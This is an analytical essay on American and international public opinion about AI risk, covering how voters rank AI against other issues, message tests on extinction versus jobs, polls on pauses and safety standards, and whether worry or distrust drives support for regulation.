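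At the other extreme, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts which one issue Congress should make a top priority. AI and housing each got 1%, and the conflict with Iran got 2%.

| What people had to do | Poll | When (2026) | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the most important problem, with no list | Gallup | April–September | 1% or less (all technology) |
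| Choose one top priority for Congress | Navigator Research | May | 1% |
| Choose the two biggest issues | Puck | July | 4% |
| Give their two top issues | Jain | May–June | 6% |
| Say which issues were among the most important | AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | October | 35% |

About a third of Americans seem to regard AI as one of several important issues, but very few put it first. It is harder to tell whether AI has become a higher priority over time. Only Gallup's question, of those in the table, has a series of comparable results, and they show no rise up to September. Navigator Research didn't offer AI as an answer in its four earlier surveys, so there is no earlier figure to compare with its latest one.

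Other polls before the elections of 3 November agree that the economy came first. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) puts the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten said the state of democracy, according to *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (PBS News, 2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

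*Data centres*, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need, did become an election issue. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that opposition to them rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in exit polls that they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their community.

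Very little of this seems to be about extinction. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* reports that people complain about electricity costs, land, water and a lack of jobs, and that candidates tied data centres to the cost of living. It also links these complaints to wider fears about AI, including lost jobs and a loss of human agency. A voter angry about an electricity bill could therefore help push AI up the rankings without thinking about extinction.

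Findings outside America are similar, although the data are older. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. War, climate change, unemployment and mental health all ranked above AI as problems. That year, Gallup also asked people in 107 countries an open question about the biggest national problem. The economy was the most common answer worldwide, while Americans most often named politics, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

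Senior congressional staff expected AI to matter little in the midterms. In April 2026, 6% thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a low ranking matters because organised interests and officials have more influence over policy when the public isn't paying attention.

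### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, a researcher at the Seismic Foundation, and his colleagues wanted to know how campaigners could get people to pay attention. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans recruited from online panels. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

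They used *maximum difference scaling*. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. A typical respondent saw each message three or four times. A message that people picked as most compelling about as often as least compelling scored around zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so Trippenbach and colleagues overstate the result when they call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

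Trippenbach and colleagues infer from this that campaigners should start with jobs and children. They argue that talk of extinction fails because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They hope that anger about present harms will lead to general rules, such as safety testing before release and independent audits, which would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They admit that a campaign might instead produce only age limits on chatbots.

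The test supports a narrower conclusion than this, because preferring a message is different from acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded only which messages people found most and least compelling.

The scores are also relative. Suppose four messages would persuade 30, 29, 28 and 27 people in every thousand to sign a petition, and that respondents could sense the order. Everybody would pick the fourth message as the least compelling, so it would get the worst possible score despite being nearly as effective as the first. If the numbers were 300, 200, 100 and 0, the scores would be the same. So the test can't show that messages about extinction fail to persuade anyone, or that messages about jobs persuade many.

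Three messages are a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because people disliked one message, about an AI therapist that had made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was about zero. Better-written messages might have raised the score for existential risk by a similar amount.

The results don't fit the psychological explanations well either. If people turned away from reminders of death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too. Participants in focus groups about children also weren't avoiding the subject of death, since they repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The third explanation, about personal connection, fits better, but few Americans have personal experience of weapons of mass destruction. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have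 no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI.

Jobs may also be a less useful issue for campaigners than the scores suggest. People in the focus groups cared a lot about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Similarly, many people did not campaign against nuclear weapons because they felt they could do little to change things.

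### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings fear that the warnings distract from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments and published the results in April 2025. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes how some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how concerned the participants were about present and future dangers.

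Headlines about catastrophe increased fear of a catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher.

Respondents in the message test had to choose between messages, so the extinction message could gain support only by taking it from messages about jobs or children. The extinction headlines affected Hoes and Gilardi's participants, who faced no such choice. An extinction warning can therefore be less compelling than a message about jobs and still change what people think.

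The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a reader who hears about extinction stops caring about bias. Extinction could still displace discrimination on front pages and in parliamentary debates, where space and time are limited, even if readers can care about both. That effect is harder to test. The experiments also can't show what years of warnings would do, because participants only read a few headlines in an online study.

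### Would a crisis change the ranking?

Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks AI ranks low because most voters haven't yet felt its effects. On this view, the danger is theoretical, and opinion could change quickly once it becomes real. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it might take a crisis for voters to rank AI higher.

Jain gives the example of abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular but gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans. The Argument's poll contains a hint of the same thing for AI. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. The invasion of Ukraine also changed opinion quickly, pushing nuclear war up Britons' list of likely causes of extinction.

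Data centres are probably the best evidence for this view, because opposition grew as companies proposed building them in particular towns. But a rise in priority may not last. In Puck's July 2026 survey, four years after the ruling, only 2% of voters put abortion among the two biggest issues. The attention that *The Day After* brought to nuclear war faded within weeks.

A second reading is that people are sensibly dealing with more immediate problems. In Puck's survey, 18% of voters struggled to pay for basic necessities and another 31% could only just afford them. For these people, the cost of living is a problem every week, and a government could plausibly do something about it before the next election. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos quoted by techyes, says there is only "a certain amount of oxygen for the top issues". In 2026, a war and high prices took up much of the public's attention.

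The second reading seems to explain the current rankings better. It accounts for the low figures for education and abortion as well as AI, and people don't think of schools as a remote danger. It works less well for the 27% who called extinction likely. Putting groceries first is reasonable for them only if they think extinction is far off, doubt that their vote can prevent it, or don't quite believe what they told the pollster, and the poll can't show which of these is true.

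Both readings could be true, since people can have good reasons to rank AI low today and still change their minds after a disaster, but they lead to different predictions. If AI ranks low mainly because the danger is remote, a serious accident should raise its rank even while prices stay high. If it ranks low mainly because other problems compete with it, it should rise when the war ends and prices settle, even without an accident.

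The kind of crisis that came first would also matter. A wave of layoffs would make people demand job protections, and more teenage deaths linked to a chatbot would make them demand rules for chatbots. Either could put AI at the top of Gallup's list while leaving extinction as low among people's priorities as it is now.

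## Support for safety measures

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how important it was for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Ninety-one per cent said it was important (74% very, 17% somewhat), and 7% said it was unimportant. A "guardrail" could be anything from a warning label to a licence companies need to train a model, and the question didn't mention anything people would have to give up, so the result is weak evidence of which rules the public would accept.

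When Quinnipiac then mentioned a drawback, 86% still supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. But most respondents would have little objection to a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from the same month in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The 64% would see a slowdown as a benefit. The supporters of the standards must also include at least 22% of adults who did not think AI was developing too quickly.

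A tougher question would include a downside that would affect respondents personally, such as a higher price for the AI tools they use or a three-year wait for a new medicine.

### When people have to choose

Quinnipiac also gave respondents four opinions about what American AI companies should do and asked which was closest to their own. Thirty per cent chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS News had similarly reported twelve days earlier that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

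Although 77% want to slow or stop AI, 70% did not choose to stop it, so campaigners and lobbyists can both cite accurate figures in their favor. The option to stop is less drastic than it sounds, because the stop would last only until someone can evaluate the systems. One person might expect that to take a month, while another might think it will never be possible.

Public First's poll for Politico that month did not offer slowing down as an option. According to The Express Tribune, 48% said AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. People who would have preferred a slowdown had to pick one of these or neither. If everyone who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll would also have chosen Politico's pause, the pause would need only about 18 of the 47 percentage points for "slow down" to reach 48%. The two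 polls are therefore compatible, even though one seems to show much more support for caution.

Politico's question divided the parties more than most questions did. Landymore reports that Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%.

Several other polls have asked people to choose between caution and speed. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes one by the polling firm Harris, and Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes one for Fox News. Rutgers asked a similar question about regulation.

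| Cautious option | Other option | Source | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get AI right first time, even if breakthroughs come later | Develop it quickly, even if that means mistakes | Axios, May 2025 | 77–23 |
| Develop AI carefully to manage the risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | Balara, December 2025 | about 80–20 |
| Regulate strictly because of the risks | Regulate minimally to promote innovation | Rutgers, August 2026 | 59–25 |
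| Pause, because AI is good enough | Continue, because of the benefits | The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 48–31 |

The majority shrinks as the cautious option becomes more demanding. Almost anyone can favour being careful, even people who would oppose every actual rule. Part of the drop is because 16% of people in the Rutgers survey and 21% in Politico's chose neither side, but without them the cautious shares are 70% and 61%, still below the first two rows.

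In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The institute had a stake in the result, since it campaigns for such policies and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but news organisations have reported similar figures.

Most of this support came before the warnings of September 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In May 2026, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

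### Would people accept falling behind China?

President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Balara's 80–20 split suggests that few voters agree, but the question allowed them to assume that the US would stay ahead even if it was careful. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults said it was highly important for the government's approach to AI to include competing with China, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

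People could rate both goals highly, and at least a quarter of adults must have done so. These ratings don't show which goal they would give up if the two conflicted. To find out, a pollster would have to ask whether the United States should pause even if China carried on, and then ask a random half of the sample whether it should pause if China agreed to pause too.

Evidence from other countries suggests that the second version might not be much more popular in America. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to compare pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one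 affected people's choices, a design called a *conjoint experiment*.

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Who was in charge and whether the rules were national or international each made only about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. People in China also favored safety, but by a margin so small that it could be due to chance.

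People in most of the countries preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. An international slowdown would depend on these two countries. But the proposals dealt with AI at work, in policing and in war, and people might feel differently about an agreement to prevent human extinction.

### Earlier polls on a pause

YouGov first asked about a pause on 3 April 2023, a few days after the open letter. In the question, it told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months, and it quoted their warning. Sixty-nine per cent of Americans supported a pause and 13% opposed it. In a follow-up poll later that month, YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question.

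| What the question included | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The letter and its warning | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, its warning and a reply from critics | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect. That is a reasonable reading, but each version went to only about 330 people, so differences of up to about 7 points could be due to chance.

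The second version repeated the original question word for word, but support was 8 points lower than at the start of the month, a bigger drop than chance would normally produce. News of the letter was no longer fresh, and different questions came before this one. The second poll also covered adult citizens instead of all adults, but the two groups overlap so much that this probably made little difference.

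Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question that April and found 51% in favour of a pause, 25% against, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. It told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and it gave the opposing view of "other technology leaders". YouGov's third version also included an opposing view, but attributed it to "critics". People who know little about a subject may agree with whichever side seems to have more experts, and Rethink Priorities' wording made the two sides look more evenly matched.

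Between 51% and 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause in April 2023, depending on who asked and how. We can't infer a trend from these figures and Politico's 48%, because Politico's question gave a different reason for pausing and, as reported, set no time limit.

Regulation was more popular. In the same poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 70% of adults wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21% were opposed. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January 2023 and found a much narrower majority of 55% to 41%. Democrats supported an agency more than others did, but support for a pause hardly differed by party. Rethink Priorities suggested that some people may have pictured a pause as a voluntary step by companies.

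### Which attitudes go with support

In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 data, people were more likely to support a pause if they expected AI to do more harm than good, worried about AI in daily life, or thought AI was likely to cause extinction within 50 years. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause.

People who expected more good than harm were again less supportive of an FDA-style agency, but the links between support and worry or expected extinction were not robust. This may be because people see such an agency as normal. They can want drugs checked before sale without being worried about them. A pause is an unusual step, and people may need to feel that something is badly wrong before they support it.

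Later studies also found that people who see more risk want stricter rules. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a 2023 American survey and found that perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning some systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who considered AI a high risk were more likely to say it requires regulation and had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. This preference was also stronger among people who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected AI to affect them personally.

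People can believe AI is risky, though, without feeling anxious about it. Researchers who measure anxiety carefully often don't ask about policy. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) gave 1,151 adults nine measures, including fear of a machine revolt and anxiety about losing a job to AI, but none measured support for a policy. Rutgers asked about both feelings and regulation in its August 2026 survey, so its data could show whether the half of Americans who say they are worried are also the ones who want strict rules.

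Even a strong link wouldn't show that worry *causes* support. Imagine 100 people, half of whom distrust AI companies. Forty of the 50 distrustful people worry about AI, compared with 10 of the 50 trusting ones. Now suppose that worry has no effect at all on policy views, and that 80% of distrustful people and 40% of trusting people support a pause whether or not they worry. Among the 50 worriers, the number of supporters is

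40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4 = 36

which is 72%. Among the 50 calm people it is

10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4 = 24

or 48%. A pollster would find a gap of 24 points between worried and calm people, and a campaigner might conclude that making people worry would win them over. In this example it would achieve nothing.

Researchers can address this by comparing worried and calm people who trust the companies equally, which would remove the gap in the example. But they can do this only for traits they measured, and it doesn't help if supporting a safety measure leads people to worry, rather than the reverse. For example, a person who signs a petition for a pause may start reading about AI every day and become worried.

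### Do calm people support safety measures as much as anxious ones?

No published comparison seems to answer this directly, but the totals set some limits. Suppose a share *S* of the public supports a measure and a share *W* is worried. Support among the calm is lowest if every worried person is a supporter, which gives

lowest possible support among the calm = (*S* − *W*) / (1 − *W*)

Support among the calm is highest if as many supporters as possible are calm, which gives *S* / (1 − *W*), capped at 100%.

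| Measure | Support | Worried | Support among the calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA-style agency, April 2023 | 70% | 28% | 58–97% |
| Pause on some AI research, April 2023 | 51% | 28% | 32–71% |
| Strict regulation, August 2026 | 59% | 50% | 18–100% |
| Independent standards even if slower, September 2026 | 86% | 50% | 72–100% |

The first two rows each use a single Rethink Priorities poll, where "worried" means worrying at least a fair amount in daily life. The third uses a single Rutgers survey, where "worried" means describing oneself as worried. The last row is less exact because it combines the Rutgers figure for worry with Quinnipiac's figure for support.

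Most calm people must therefore have supported an FDA-style agency in 2023, and probably at least seven in ten of them support independent standards now. People clearly don't need to be anxious to support measures like these. The possible range of calm people's support for a pause is much wider. They could have been more supportive than worried people, but that is unlikely because worry went with support in Rethink Priorities' models. For example, if 45% of calm people had backed a pause, 66% of worried people would have had to back it for overall support to be 51%.

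When nearly everyone supports a measure, worried and calm people can't differ much in their support for it. Overall, 91% of people want guardrails. If half the country is worried and all of that half want guardrails, then 82% of the calm half must want them too, so support among the worried can exceed support among the calm by at most 18 points. Researchers should therefore test the effect of worry on support for measures that divide the public, such as a pause.

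People can support AI safety standards without being concerned about extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of adults were concerned about AI threatening human survival and 86% supported safety standards. At least 59% of adults were therefore concerned and supported the standards, which is at least 81% of those who were concerned. At least 13% of adults, or nearly half of the 27% who didn't say they were concerned, also supported the standards. They may have had fraud, jobs or their children's privacy in mind.

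If 28% of Americans still worry about AI in daily life, as in 2023, then at least 31% of adults must be concerned about human survival, calm, and in favour of standards. If 50% worry, the minimum drops to 9%. The real figures are probably a good deal higher than these minimums, but the calculation depends on combining different surveys.

Research on climate change is a useful comparison because people have had decades to form opinions about it. Nicholas Smith and Anthony Leiserowitz reported in 2014 that Americans' emotions predicted their support for climate policy better than their cultural values or demographic traits did. Worry, interest and hope were all associated with greater support. If the same is true of AI, worry may well be linked to support for safety measures, but someone who finds the subject interesting and thinks the problem solvable could support them just as firmly as someone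 who dreads AI.

That study was also correlational. Climate change divides American political parties far more than AI does, so worry about the climate may partly reflect someone's political side.

A better test would raise worry without changing anything else. The closest example for nuclear war is the film *The Day After*, which made viewers think about the danger more without measurably changing the policies they wanted, though most already supported a nuclear freeze. For AI, a researcher could show a vivid film about a takeover to a random half of a sample and give the other half a dry summary of the same argument. If the film raised worry and support for a pause, but not the perceived likelihood of extinction, that would be good evidence that worry itself increases support.

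### Distrust of AI companies

People may want rules for AI because they dislike the companies that make it. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Three per cent trusted them a lot. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general and found that 27% of Americans trusted them a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before but above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

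People also suspect the companies' motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power, and the same share thought the companies wanted to replace human workers. Yet 71% also thought they were trying to advance science and medicine, which means many people believe the companies want both power and scientific progress.

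People who distrust AI companies have a good reason to support independent standards even if they never think about extinction. Distrust could also make them less likely to believe in the danger. In a Politico poll reported by The Express Tribune, 26% thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity are marketing their products, while about half thought the warnings were sincere. People who see the warnings as marketing may still want someone to inspect the companies.

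Studies disagree about whether distrust of technology companies is linked to support for regulating AI. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. They cite similar results from energy policy, where people who trust the fuel industry are less supportive of rules on petrol supply. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI.

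Bullock's team asked about slowing or banning AI, which would hurt the companies directly. Lundgren and Tallberg instead asked whether AI "requires regulation", and people who trust the companies may well agree that it does. Lundgren and Tallberg also included perceived risk in the same statistical model. If distrust increases support by making AI seem riskier, most of that effect would appear in the model as an effect of perceived risk, and distrust would look unimportant.

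Their experiment is more helpful because it randomly varied who would be in charge. If distrust of companies were the main reason people want regulation, respondents should strongly prefer a government regulator to self-regulation. They preferred one by only about 3 points, and had no clear preference for AI at work, where it affects many people most directly. By comparison, they preferred safety over innovation by 12 points. This suggests that people care more about what the rules are for than about whether companies are in charge of them.

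A defender of the distrust explanation could reply that neither regulator appealed to people because they don't trust the government either. American polling partly supports this. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a better job of handling AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. In their review of earlier research, Dreksler and colleagues also found broad support for governing AI but low to middling trust in those who would do it. The word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question may therefore have attracted people who would have rejected standards set by either Congress or the companies. Asking half the sample about "government" standards instead would show how many people the word attracted.

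The evidence on trust in government is also mixed. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of regulation, which fits research on environmental taxes, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no link. Risk is the only one of these predictors that both studies support, so it is the safer explanation for now. Distrust probably adds to support for measures aimed directly at the companies.

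### From support to action

Denise, the bus dispatcher, told a pollster that she strongly supports compulsory testing of new AI systems. She will vote on that basis only if the candidates differ on testing, she knows that they do, and she cares about it more than the issues on which she prefers the other candidate. She will probably choose a candidate who promises cheaper rent over one who promises testing.

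The last condition fails for most voters, since only 6% put AI among their top two issues in Jain's poll. The first two may fail as well. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found little partisan disagreement about AI in a 2026 survey, and the political scientist Matt Levendusky said "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". He thought either party could gain if it convinced people it had the right approach. But if both parties adopted popular safety measures, voters would have no reason to choose between them on AI. Politicians might still pass a law without anyone changing their vote.

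Denise doesn't have to weigh AI against rent in the same way when she writes to an official or gives money, but it takes time or cash, and she has to believe it would achieve something. *Beyond the machine*, a study of public trust in AI, cites risk communication research which found that people's belief that they can make a difference affects how they respond collectively to new risks. A letter about global AI development seems unlikely to change much. A proposed data centre is a more manageable target, because a local council can refuse it and neighbours can attend the meeting. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, including 31% who strongly opposed them.

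Most of the opponents therefore felt strongly. Intensity and emotion both affect whether people act, but ordinary support questions often miss intensity. Rutgers found that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Campaigners against nuclear weapons thought anger was more useful than fear, but the Rutgers survey doesn't show whether angry people did anything about AI.

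Worry may matter more for action than for support. A calm person can tell a pollster they "strongly support" a measure as easily as a worried one can. But people have to think of writing a letter without being prompted, and those who often worry about AI have more occasions to think of it. The Michigan high-school seniors who often worried about nuclear war were also more inclined to take part in politics, though their interest in politics may have come first.

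Researchers could cheaply test whether worried supporters of safety measures do more than calm ones. At the end of a survey about worry and policy, they could offer each respondent a ready-made message to their representative and record who sends it. They could also give each respondent a $5 bonus to keep or donate to a group on either side of the debate. If calm supporters sent as many messages and donated as much as worried ones, campaigners would have little reason to frighten people.
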